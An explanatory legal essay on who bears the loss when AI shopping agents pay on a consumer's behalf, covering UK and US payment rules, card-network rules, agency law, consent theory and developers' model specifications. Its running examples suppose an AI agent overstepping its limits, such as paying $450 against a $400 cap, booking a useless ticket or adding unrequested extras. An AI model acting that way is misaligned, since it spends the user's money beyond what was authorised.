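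But approving a short screen can become routine too. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a year and two of the purchases are wrong. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time, and will have little reason to start reading. A fingerprint scan does not solve this, because it may take less attention than typing a password.

One remedy is to ask less often and make each request more informative. Article 26's middle setting allows the consumer to confirm only purchases above a certain price. Such a rule can fail because small charges add up, as they did under Amazon's $20 threshold. A limit on total monthly spending would help. For the Lisbon ticket, the useful prompt would have been "one-hour connection, you must recheck your bags", which a $400 price threshold would never have produced.

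The conflict-of-interest rule could worsen consumers' habit of dismissing prompts. If most agents earn commissions, most purchases will trigger a confirmation, and consumers may learn to dismiss the conflict warning too. Legal 500 is more optimistic, arguing that the rule reserves autonomy for agents without conflicts. Which effect is stronger will depend largely on how many agent providers can rely on subscriptions instead of commissions.

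Asking the user to approve a specific purchase is worth the interruption when the purchase is expensive, unusual or hard to undo, and a non-refundable flight is often all three. For weekly groceries, one carefully considered agreement with a spending cap may reflect the user's wishes better than 50 approvals given without thinking.

Approving a payment without reading the screen should usually still count as consent to the payment. The bank cannot see whether the customer read the screen, and customers could otherwise escape almost any payment by claiming they hadn't. But an unread approval is much weaker evidence that the customer wanted every detail of the purchase, and it should not protect a business that designed the screen so that people would miss the charge.

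### Proving consent to the Lisbon ticket

Proving consent requires showing what the person saw, when they saw it, and what they did in response. A log entry reading "user approved" leaves out most of this. Amazon changed its purchase screens and password rules several times, so the same tap could be good evidence of consent in one month and poor evidence in another. The record must therefore include the version of the screen that the customer saw.

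Timing matters because people withdraw consent and prices change. Approval of a $385 fare does not cover a $395 fare, even though both are below the spending limit. The record of the person's actions should show whether they actively chose or left a default in place and, if possible, who was holding the device. For standing consent, it should also include the limits in force when the agent paid. Recording those limits is one purpose of signed mandates.

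The three settings in Article 26 would leave quite different evidence about the flight:

| Setting | What the traveller saw and did | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | Saw the airline and the $385 price, and approved with a fingerprint | Consent to the payment, and to the short connection if the screen showed it |
| Confirm purchases over $400 | Set the threshold and wrote the instruction, but never saw this ticket | Consent to some purchases under $400, with room to argue about this one |
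| Confirm nothing | Chose the setting and wrote the instruction | Consent to let the agent buy a flight, with the same room to argue |

Suppose the traveller's card came from a UK issuer whose terms accept approval in its app as consent. If the traveller approved the $385 payment there, the payment is authorised under regulation 67, even if the ticket is useless. The traveller's complaint would then be about the purchase, and the issuer's record of consent to the payment would not resolve it.

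If the traveller chose to confirm nothing, and the issuer's terms recognise only approvals in its app, any payment the agent managed to make with stored card details would be unauthorised under regulation 67. This would be so even though the traveller had asked for a flight to Lisbon under $400 and the agent had bought one. Finding a perfect direct flight would not change the result.

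## When a delegate exceeds instructions

UK payment law starts from the payer's consent, while US law on consumer payments relies more on authority. US law has long dealt with people who had permission to use a card and then exceeded that permission. Suppose a cardholder lends a cousin a debit card to buy $50 of groceries, and the cousin also buys a $600 phone. The cardholder will usually have to pay for the phone. Banks and their lawyers are now trying to work out whether the same is true when the borrower is an AI agent.

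### Lending a debit card

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes the definition of an unauthorised transfer, with official comments, in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. A transfer is unauthorised only if it meets three conditions:

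- a person other than the consumer initiated it;
- that person had no actual authority to initiate it;
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

Some transfers that meet all three conditions are still excluded. The most important exclusion covers transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave an access device, which is a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to make transfers. The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

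An official comment applies this to delegates who exceed their instructions. If a consumer gives a family member or co-worker an access device and permission to make transfers, and that person "exceeds the authority given", the consumer is "fully liable" until the bank receives the notice. Under the three conditions alone, the bank might have had to refund the phone, because the cousin had no actual authority to buy it, but the exclusion means the bank doesn't have to.

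The notice must reach the bank and end the person's permission. Telling the cousin to stop is not enough, and disconnecting an AI agent in its own app probably isn't either. A customer who phones the bank to say "my cousin may spend only $50" has set a limit without ending the cousin's permission, so the call is not clearly the notice that the regulation describes.

A victim of theft gets much better treatment. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve, sets out the limits on what a consumer can lose. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss can lose at most $50, and one who reports later can generally lose at most $500. There is no cap on losses from transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised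 one, if the bank can show that earlier notice would have prevented them. The bank cannot raise these limits for carelessness, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card.

A person who writes the PIN on a card and leaves it in a bar may lose $50, while a person who lends the card to a trusted relative with a clear limit may lose everything in the account. This makes more sense as a rule about choosing a delegate than as a way to reward care. The lender chose the relative and could have handed over cash instead, and the bank had no say in either decision. The exclusion does not apply to someone who obtained the card by fraud or robbery, since the consumer did not freely choose that person.

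### A $500 limit and a company jet

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, governs credit cards. Its cap on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is also $50, but its test of authority is broader. As Chargeflow summarises it, use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Implied authority is the part of actual authority that a principal gives without stating it explicitly. For example, an employer who puts someone in charge of a delivery van has probably authorised them to buy fuel for it.

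In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals considered a case in which a delegate exceeded a spending limit. Robert Martin gave his card to a business associate for use in a joint venture and told him orally to charge no more than $500. The bill came to about $5,300. Martin said he had also written to American Express beforehand, asking it not to let the account exceed $1,000. He argued that the charges were unauthorised and that federal law limited his liability to $50.

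The court ruled against Martin. It held that a cardholder who voluntarily lets someone else use a card, without fraud or duress, has authorised that use and is responsible for the charges. The associate's authority was at least apparent even after he charged more than $500. The court worried that, under the rule Martin proposed, a dishonest cardholder could collude with friends by letting them run up a large bill and then paying only $50 of it.

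In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit considered a more subtle limit. PHH had issued Towers a card for buying fuel for a leased corporate jet. Towers let the jet's chief pilot use the card, but maintained that he was not allowed to use it for charter flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for charters. The court applied ordinary agency law and found that he had apparent authority, because the fuel sellers were dealing with the pilot in charge of the jet, who had its fuel card, and the distinction between charters and other flights was a private matter between him and Towers.

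Apparent authority requires the principal to have created the appearance of authority. Towers did so by giving the pilot the card and the job. A thief with stolen card details may look just as much like an authorised buyer, but the cardholder did not create that appearance.

Private limits usually do not bind people who never heard of them. A fuel seller can check that the card works and that the buyer seems to be in charge of the aircraft, but it cannot check what the owner told the pilot in private. The owner can reduce the risk by choosing a more reliable pilot, getting a card with a lower limit or reading the statements. If private limits bound merchants, they would need to call the owner before every sale, and the card would lose most of its value to honest customers too. A private limit can still bind the people who agreed to it. Martin could presumably have tried to recover everything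 above $500 from his associate.

The two decisions give different results when a third party knows about the limit. Under the broad rule in *Martin*, voluntarily handing over the card is enough to make the cardholder liable, and even a letter to the issuer did not change that. Under the reasoning in *Towers*, a seller who knew that the pilot was not allowed to buy fuel for charters would have had trouble claiming that he appeared to have permission. *Towers* fits the regulation better, since "apparent authority" is a term from agency law and depends on what the other side had reason to believe.

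A claim of unauthorised use can also fail because the cardholder received a benefit. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case. The cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his account. That benefit barred him from claiming unauthorised use, even if a different person had made the charges.

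### Is software a "person"?

Both regulations predate AI agents. The obvious objection to applying the furnished-device rule to these agents is that software is not a family member or a co-worker. The CFPB's definition of a person covers natural persons and organisations, including corporations and partnerships, but does not mention software.

This objection helps consumers less than it first appears to. The main definition also uses the word "person", as the exclusion does. Under that definition, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the software is not a person and no one else initiated the payment, the consumer presumably did, using the software as a tool. The payment is then authorised even if the exclusion does not apply.

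There is some precedent for treating software as a tool. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law most states have adopted, lets "electronic agents" (programs or other automated means) form contracts for the people who use them, even if nobody reviews the result. The act covers contracts rather than liability for payments, but a court looking for an analogy would probably consider it.

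Often a company provides the agent. A consumer who types a debit card number into the company's app has given an access device to an organisation, which the regulation counts as a person. This seems the most natural reading for commercial agents. An agent that the consumer runs on a home computer fits better with the reading that treats the agent as a tool.

Scoped tokens, which work only within set limits, complicate matters. FBT Gibbons describes one used in Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which is valid only for a particular merchant and cart total. The consumer never handles such a token, which supports two arguments against the exclusion:

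- The exclusion covers a device furnished by the consumer, but the payment system supplied the token.
- An access device must be something the consumer can use to make transfers, but only the agent's system can use this token.

The bank could reply that the consumer furnished access indirectly by enrolling the card, and that "other means of access" is deliberately broad. It could add that the reason for the exclusion still holds, because the consumer, not the bank, chose the agent. No court appears to have settled the point.

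| How a court sees the payment | Does the exclusion apply? | Who pays if the agent overspends? |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer made it, using software as a tool | The court never reaches it | The consumer |
| The provider made it with card details from the consumer | Yes, until the consumer notifies the bank | The consumer |
| The provider made it with a token the consumer did not furnish | Arguably not | The bank, if the agent had no actual authority and the consumer received no benefit |

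The last row would be very good for consumers. Benton explains that the $50 and $500 tiers apply only to unauthorised transfers that involve an access device. If the token is not an access device, a consumer who reports the payment within 60 days of the statement owes nothing.

Tokens also help by making private limits visible. If the payment system has a record of a token's $400 limit, it should decline a $450 charge. If it approves the charge, the bank can hardly compare itself to the fuel sellers in *Towers*. But a token often allows more than the user's instruction does. A user might enrol an agent with a monthly cap of $1,000 and later tell it to spend no more than $400 on a flight. Unless someone updates the token, the $400 limit remains as private as Martin's was.

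### Disagreement among the lawyers

Goodwin's lawyers treat human and AI delegates alike and consider the dispute between a customer and the bank "largely settled". In their view, the customer bears the loss unless the bank breached its own security procedures or the customer had told it that the delegate's permission had ended.

The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. Its white paper followed a symposium in autumn 2025 with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but leaves open whether authorising an agent counts as providing an access device. It calls the application of the authority test to credit cards "at best, unclear". This caution is notable because the association's members would save money if the furnished-device exclusion applied. The paper wrongly lists a benefit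 to the consumer among the facts that stop the exclusion from applying. A benefit makes the consumer's position worse, because a transfer that benefits the consumer does not count as unauthorised.

FBT Gibbons expects roughly the same outcome as Goodwin but regards it as a gap in the law. In its example, a consumer asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. The consumer authorised the agent's access but disputes how the agent used it, and Regulation E only has categories for authorised and unauthorised transfers. The firm calls such payments "misauthorized".

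John Lande, a lawyer who writes for banks, thinks banks could bear the loss. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), he imagines an agent using a consumer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. He asks whether the consumer could show that the purchase brought them no benefit, and whether the agent's provider fraudulently induced them to hand over the card by implying that the agent would not make such a purchase.

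These arguments could succeed in some cases, but neither is a general solution for consumers. Showing that nobody wanted the nuggets satisfies one condition of the definition but does not remove the exclusion. The fraud argument would avoid the exclusion, but it requires deception, and most providers of faulty agents have probably not tricked anyone into supplying a card. Lande does not discuss the biggest obstacle to his theory, the official comment on delegates who exceed their authority.

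Goodwin is probably right about an agent that has the customer's actual card number. Its conclusion seems less certain for tokens that a bank or network issues for an agent, because the comment was written with borrowed cards in mind. Both regulations also require the bank to prove that a payment was authorised, so uncertainty about how an agent got its access may count against the bank.

The CFPB could resolve much of this with a new comment. It had issued no rule or guidance on AI agents when Chargeflow checked in November 2026. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked it in March to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. In August 2025 the CFPB began reconsidering who may access a consumer's financial data as the consumer's representative, and whether that representative should have a fiduciary duty to put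 the consumer's interests first. But as FBT Gibbons points out, settling those questions would not determine who pays when an agent with valid access buys the wrong thing.

### Visa makes the cardholder responsible

Visa has addressed the issue more directly. Its rules of 24 October 2026 include section 4.1.23, on companies whose agents pay with Visa credentials. Visa calls these companies Agentic Payment Providers. According to Chargeflow's summary, the section requires more of them than checking the cardholder's identity and obtaining consent:

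- Payment instructions must have an expiry date.
- The agent may use only the criteria that the cardholder defined, and must pay with the token issued for it.
- Confirmation of an order must remain available for at least 120 days after processing.
- Consent to repeated purchases lasts until it expires or the cardholder changes or cancels it.

Visa may disqualify a provider, but section 4.1.23.10 of its rules makes the cardholder responsible for any actions the provider takes. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter article on Visa's European launch in July, quotes an earlier version of the rules, which similarly made the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

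So if an agent ignores a $400 limit, the provider has broken its duty to follow the cardholder's criteria, but the cardholder is still responsible for the payment. The two provisions are compatible because one regulates the provider's conduct and the other determines whose payment it is. This is much like the case of the lender and the cousin.

It is less clear whether the rule legally binds cardholders. Visa says its rules govern the participation of financial institutions in its system, and a cardholder is not a financial institution. Cardholders would have to be made responsible some other way, such as through the card agreement. According to TinyFish, Visa's requirements include an acknowledgement of responsibility by the cardholder, which may be intended for this purpose.

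An acknowledgement cannot override Regulation E. As Benton notes, a bank may not use an agreement to impose more liability for an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. So if a court decided that an overspend with a debit token was unauthorised, Visa's rule would not make the consumer liable for it. The acknowledgement might have more effect on credit cards, because an issuer could cite it as evidence that the cardholder had given the agent authority.

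Visa also promises cardholders that they will not pay for unauthorised transactions. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Visa has confirmed this guarantee covers transactions initiated by AI agents. This coverage is easy to reconcile with section 4.1.23 if the agent belongs to a thief, but much harder if it is the cardholder's own, because the section treats that agent's actions as the cardholder's responsibility.

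American Express has committed to covering mistaken purchases by AI agents registered on its network, according to another vendor's post, Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* FBT Gibbons reports that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026. A consumer's protection when an agent makes a mistake may therefore depend on which card the agent used.

### The dispute with the provider

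Whether an agent followed its instructions may matter little to a bank, but it is central to a dispute with the company that provides the agent. Goodwin thinks this dispute is where "the real risk lives", because the payment statutes do not resolve it. A provider that follows the card networks' rules may avoid fines from the networks, but its customer can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority the customer delegated.

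Some of these claims should be simple. If a customer selects "refundable tickets only" from the provider's menu of preferences and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket, the product has not worked as offered. Claims are harder to deal with when the customer gave no instruction on the point. Goodwin recommends that providers specify how much discretion the agent has over anything the customer left out. Customers should also be able to narrow or withdraw the agent's authority, with the change taking effect before its next transaction.

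Consumers may not pursue small claims in practice. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of a consumer who asks for five apples and receives five pounds of them, or about 20 apples. The consumer might have a claim in contract, negligence or product liability, but 15 extra apples are worth too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Participants at the association's symposium doubted that consumers would bring many small tort or product liability claims, partly because most online providers' terms require arbitration and restrict class actions. They also doubted that consumers could negotiate better terms. The association expects many customers to complain to their bank instead of suing, even when the agent made the mistake.

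Regulators could deal with problems that affect many customers. Symposium participants suggested that a provider might commit an unfair or deceptive practice if, for example, it concealed that its agent could buy only from certain merchants. Chargeflow reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned in September 2026 against using agents to shield companies from blame, but also said it was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

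Sometimes the provider is the only party the user can realistically pursue. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Payments settle immediately, and the system gives consumers no way to reverse them. The firm also believes that Regulation E's protections do not apply to these payments. An agent allowed to choose how to pay may therefore give up the user's right to a bank dispute without anyone discussing it.

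### The Lisbon flight under US rules

Suppose the traveller gave the agent provider a US debit card number, and the agent paid $450 despite the $400 limit. The provider probably counts as a person to whom the traveller furnished an access device, so the bank can refuse a refund even though the agent disobeyed. The traveller's case is weaker for the $385 ticket, because the agent broke no stated limit. The exclusion for furnished devices would apply even if a useless ticket brought the traveller no benefit.

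If the traveller paid by credit card, the issuer would rely on actual or apparent authority. The traveller set up the agent to buy a flight, and it bought one. The airline had no reason to know about the $400 limit. The traveller could also claim under Regulation Z that the purchase did not arrive as agreed, but the airline supplied the itinerary it sold. Goodwin warns merchants to expect this kind of claim from customers who simply regret a purchase. The claim then goes through the billing dispute and chargeback procedure.

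A token capped at $400 should stop the $450 payment but not the $385 one. Timing could matter more than any limit. If the traveller cancels the trip at nine but tells only the agent, and the agent buys the ticket at ten, the bank can still treat the debit payment as authorised. The furnished-device exclusion would no longer apply if the traveller had also told the bank at nine to stop honouring the agent's payments.

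In a claim against the provider, the $450 purchase is a clear breach of the instruction, although the parties might disagree about the loss. It could be $50 if the traveller takes the flight, or the full fare if the traveller would not have gone at that price and cannot get a refund. The $385 purchase is harder to call a breach, because the traveller would have to rely on the unstated condition that the ticket be usable.

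## How far an instruction reaches beyond its words

Whether the agent disobeyed the traveller by buying the $385 ticket depends on how much an instruction contains besides its words. Three standards are possible:

- The literal standard permits whatever the stated terms cover, and nothing else.
- The reasonable-agent standard permits whatever a sensible agent, knowing what this one knew, would understand the principal to be asking for.
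- The private-wish standard permits whatever the principal really wanted, even if nobody else could have known it.

Small changes to the Lisbon trip pull them apart.

| What the agent does | Literal | Reasonable agent | Private wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the $385 ticket with the unusable connection | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Buys a $410 direct flight that the traveller would gladly have paid for | Not permitted | Not permitted without asking | Permitted |
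| Buys a good $385 flight that lands at 11 p.m., when the traveller has a dinner at eight but never mentioned it | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Gives the airline the traveller's date of birth, which it needs to issue a ticket | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The literal standard is the easiest to apply, and software can apply it. But the traveller would have to think of every way a ticket can be bad, and an agent that followed the standard strictly could not fill in the booking form. The private-wish standard fits the reason people use agents, which is to get what they want. But no agent could reliably meet it, because the agent would be at fault over a dinner it had never heard of, and a traveller who regretted a purchase could always claim to have wanted something else. The reasonable-agent standard avoids these problems but is vague, so two honest people can disagree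 about how short a connection a sensible agent would accept.

### What the agent reasonably believed

US agency law uses a version of the reasonable-agent standard. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements that summarise the law US courts have developed. Restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Under section 2.01 of the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the agent to act that way. The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations to the agent", meaning what the principal conveyed through words or conduct.

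Open Casebook's *Agency*, part of a free law textbook, reproduces section 2.02, under which an agent's authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct specify or imply. It also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as when the driver of a delivery van buys fuel.

Section 2.02 also explains when an agent's reading of an instruction is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it may rely on that meaning, however odd. For example, a traveller might always use "Friday" to mean the overnight flight that leaves on Thursday. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context. That context includes circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty, so the agent may not fill a gap in the instruction with whatever earns it a commission.

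An agent's authority depends on what it could reasonably believe the traveller wanted, so it can be wider than the words of the instruction, as with the fuel, or narrower, as with the bad ticket. If the agent could see that the traveller had an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, it could not reasonably believe that the traveller wanted the ticket. Wishes the agent has no reason to know about do not limit its authority, so an agent that never heard about the dinner has actual authority to buy the 11 p.m. flight. If the airline's page had wrongly shown the bags going straight through to Lisbon, the agent might have had authority to buy the $385 ticket, even though it was just as useless.

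An agent can use general knowledge to interpret an instruction, but even a good guess about what the principal wants cannot replace an instruction. In an example from Open Casebook, an assistant buys the boss a $5 coffee because of a magazine article and asks the seller to bill the boss. The assistant probably lacks actual authority, because the belief that the boss wanted this came from the magazine and not from anything the boss conveyed. An AI agent that adds lounge access because similar travellers tend to like it has much the same problem.

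In a harder problem from the textbook, a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques. The manager understands this to exclude any other agreement. A magazine sends a cheque with a term printed on the back, under which endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The photographer asked the manager to endorse cheques, but the manager does not believe the photographer wants to give up any claims, so under section 2.01 the manager has no actual authority to release them. AI agents will often be in this position, because a single click on "Book now" can buy a ticket and accept a paid membership.

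Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree, even if nobody has cancelled it. If the traveller was going to Lisbon for a conference, and the agent reads an email saying the organisers have called it off, the agent should not buy the ticket. Under section 3.10, an explicit cancellation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

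A purchase made without actual authority may still bind the traveller, because the airline may be able to rely on apparent authority or the traveller may later accept the ticket. The lack of actual authority matters more between the traveller and whoever acted as the agent, who has a duty under section 8.09 to stay within that authority.

### When an agent has to ask

Sections 2.01 and 2.02 require an agent's belief to be reasonable, which often implies that it should ask for clarification, though neither section has a separate rule saying so. If an agent sees two plausible readings and could find out in a minute which is right, it will have trouble showing that it was reasonable to pick one and spend $385 without asking.

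As a rough test, the agent should ask whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the principal would object, *L* is the loss if so, and *c* is the burden of asking. If there is a one in four chance that the traveller would reject a non-refundable $385 ticket, the expected loss is about $96, which easily justifies a text message. If the agent can cancel free within 24 hours, *L* is close to zero, so it can book first and tell the traveller afterwards. An AI agent can send a question instantly, so *c* is mostly the demand on the traveller's limited attention.

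The test should not apply to stated limits. An agent may be 95% sure that the traveller would pay $410 for a direct flight, but the traveller has set a lower limit, so the agent has no authority to book the flight even if it is right. It can describe the flight and ask.

An agent also has options besides acting and asking. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an assistant with a standing mandate must choose between acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining. If an agent searches on Monday for a Friday flight and finds only bad connections, it might reasonably watch fares for another day before bothering the traveller.

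### The same dispute about consent

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about the scope of consent, which is the range of acts that consent permits. By consent they mean agreement, formal or informal, that makes an act morally permissible. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty considers whether its scope depends on what the giver intended, on what the two people successfully communicated, or on the available evidence of the giver's intention. The household examples here are not Dougherty's.

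The argument for letting intention determine the scope of consent is that consent lets people control what others do to their bodies and belongings. They would have less control if someone else's misunderstanding could widen what they had agreed to. But suppose a host tells a guest, "Help yourself to anything in the fridge," while privately meaning to exclude a birthday cake, and the guest eats the cake. If intention determines scope, the guest took it without consent.

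A defender of the intention view can reply that the guest acted impermissibly but has a complete excuse. The guest does seem blameless, but the reply still implies that the guest needed an excuse. Most people would say that the guest was allowed to eat the cake, since the host chose the word "anything". The reply is stronger when the stakes are higher. If a patient's careless wording led a surgeon to remove the wrong mole, it would seem odd to say that the patient had permitted it and had no grounds for complaint.

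On the communication view, a person consents only if she intends to permit something and the receiver understands this. The view treats consent as something that happens between people, which explains why a neighbour may not take a car just because its owner is secretly willing to lend it. The view is harder to defend when a clear message goes unread. Suppose a woman leaves her flatmate a note saying that he can use her bicycle, and he takes it without seeing the note. He behaved badly, since he thought he had no permission, but it is hard to say that he used the bicycle without her consent. A defender of the view could reply that the note only offered permission, and that the offer had no effect until he read it. But then she could truthfully complain that he had no permission, even though she had written a note saying he could use the bicycle.

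On the evidence view, an instruction's scope depends on what the evidence indicates the giver intended. This accounts for the cases of the cake and the note. Its weak point is misleading evidence. If a prankster rewrites the note to include the woman's car, the flatmate has good evidence of a permission the woman never gave. The natural reply is that evidence planted by a stranger should not count. But if the woman made a slip of the pen in her own note, she would have created the misleading evidence herself, and defenders probably have to accept that it can bind her.

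Dougherty settles on a version of the evidence view. He argues that consent is behaviour that expresses the giver's will about how someone else may act, and that certain evidence about how to interpret this behaviour determines what the consent covers. One of his reasons is that people justify what they did by pointing to the other person's consent, which is difficult if the consent exists only in that person's mind.

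The Restatement is close to this position. It requires an agent's belief to rest on the principal's own manifestations, which excludes a belief based on the prankster's forged note. It also gives some weight to intention by letting an agent rely on a meaning it knows the principal has in mind. This compromise seems sensible for purchases, where a mistake usually costs money and either side could have said more. The case for following actual intention is stronger when an agent shares medical records or deletes the only copy of something, because compensation may not repair the harm.

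### Why instructions have gaps

Even a careful principal can hardly ever write instructions that cover every situation. Economists call the ideal version a complete contingent contract, which specifies what an agent will receive for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give three reasons why people can rarely write one. They cannot foresee every situation, describing the ones they do foresee takes time, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court at a reasonable cost. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

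People sometimes leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or rely on a court to fill in a term if a dispute arises. Leaving gaps is rational for a $385 flight, because listing everything that could be wrong with the itinerary would take longer than booking the flight.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the scores that designers use to train some AI systems. They take an example from earlier research in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded for carrying boxes and not penalised for breaking things, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid per box would walk around it, even if the contract didn't mention vases. The worker knows that the employer might deduct the cost of the vase or fire them, and would probably feel guilty too. Courts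 and shared norms add an unwritten term to the contract.

Giving the robot a list of norms cannot fix this, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and there is no time to go around, the worker should break the vase, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. For similar reasons, "change as little as possible" is not an adequate rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution would let AI systems consult outside norms much as people do.

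Part of this argument has weakened. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases, customs queues and missed flights, and can usually explain, if asked, why a one-hour connection is a bad idea. Ignorance of the norm is therefore less of a problem than it was for the robot. But unlike the worker, the AI agent has nothing to lose, since it will not pay for the ticket or lose its job. Its provider can face those consequences, which is one reason it matters whether users can recover losses from providers.

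Their discussion of measurement applies more directly to the flight. When a contract rewards only the parts of a job that are easy to measure, the worker neglects the rest. A garage that pays mechanics per completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Price is easier to measure than the quality of an itinerary, so an agent tuned to find the lowest fare may well choose a worse connection to get it. Economists sometimes recommend weaker incentives on the measurable part. For a travel agent, this could mean treating $400 as a ceiling and not rewarding every dollar saved below it.

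### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers now write down some of these norms. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A new part, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. This guidance is roughly the outside help that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI systems would need.

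The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new and old versions similar in philosophy and practice. But he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rules for agents to September 2025. A month later, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to assume that users want what an "average, reasonable human being" would want. Under that version, a model helping someone through a conflict with a colleague could suggest what to say, but could never message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

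For longer tasks, the model and the user had to share an understanding of the allowed sub-goals, the acceptable costs and when the model must stop and ask. The model could not go outside that scope even if doing so seemed best for the user, which rules out the $410 flight. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model states a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks whether to go ahead. A similar message about Lisbon would probably have prevented the bad ticket, because the traveller would have seen the assumption about connections or noticed that the message didn't include one.

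The same version counted buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files as side effects, and told models to prefer actions they could reverse. A model asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on general judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. According to the document, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. During long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid delays, such as asking a question while continuing other work, or making choices that are easy to undo. But it should take special care before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely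 to be worth the delay.

Both companies therefore ask for something close to the reasonable-agent standard. They differ mainly in how they limit it. OpenAI's 2025 text put more weight on an agreed scope, with a recorded maximum cost and a time after which the agent must stop. OpenAI's approach is easier to check afterwards, while Anthropic's should work better in situations nobody anticipated.

Neither document proves how a model behaved in a particular case. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect its document, and how often agents follow their instructions has to be tested. The documents could still help a traveller in a dispute, because a provider that publishes norms under which its model should check before making costly, irreversible purchases would struggle to argue that no reasonable agent would have checked.

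### Can a model have a reasonable belief?

Section 2.01 depends on what the agent believes, and it is debatable whether a language model believes anything. The section may not apply to software, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent agrees to act. A court could instead treat the company providing the AI agent as the agent, but then the company would have to hold the belief, and no one at the company had considered the Lisbon ticket.

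The most workable solution is to ask whether a reasonable agent with the system's information would have concluded that the principal wanted the action. This test doesn't require a theory of machine minds. It also changes the law less than it might seem to, because under section 2.02 most interpretations are already judged by what a reasonable person in the agent's position would think.

Belief still matters in cases like the photographer's, where the manager's understanding was narrower than the words. The nearest equivalent for a model is its reasoning text. If the agent wrote "this connection is probably too short" and then bought the ticket, that would be strong evidence against the provider. The absence of such a line would prove much less, since a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its choice. The traveller might not see the text anyway. Under OpenAI's 2025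 version, users would see at most a summary of a model's hidden reasoning.

A court would also have to decide whether to compare the AI agent with a competent human or with a competent AI agent. Goodwin's lawyers expect AI agents to fill some gaps in ways that are unreasonable by human standards. If most agents on the market ignored connection times, comparing this one with them would excuse the fault and make it the legal standard. The traveller also has little besides experience of human assistants to predict what the agent will do, especially if the provider advertises it as an assistant.

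But a purely human standard would be too lenient in some ways. Most employers would forgive a human assistant for skipping 40 pages of fare conditions, but an AI agent can read them in seconds, so it should usually know what they contain. Goodwin recommends that providers have their software analyse merchants' terms and warn users about unfavourable ones before a purchase.

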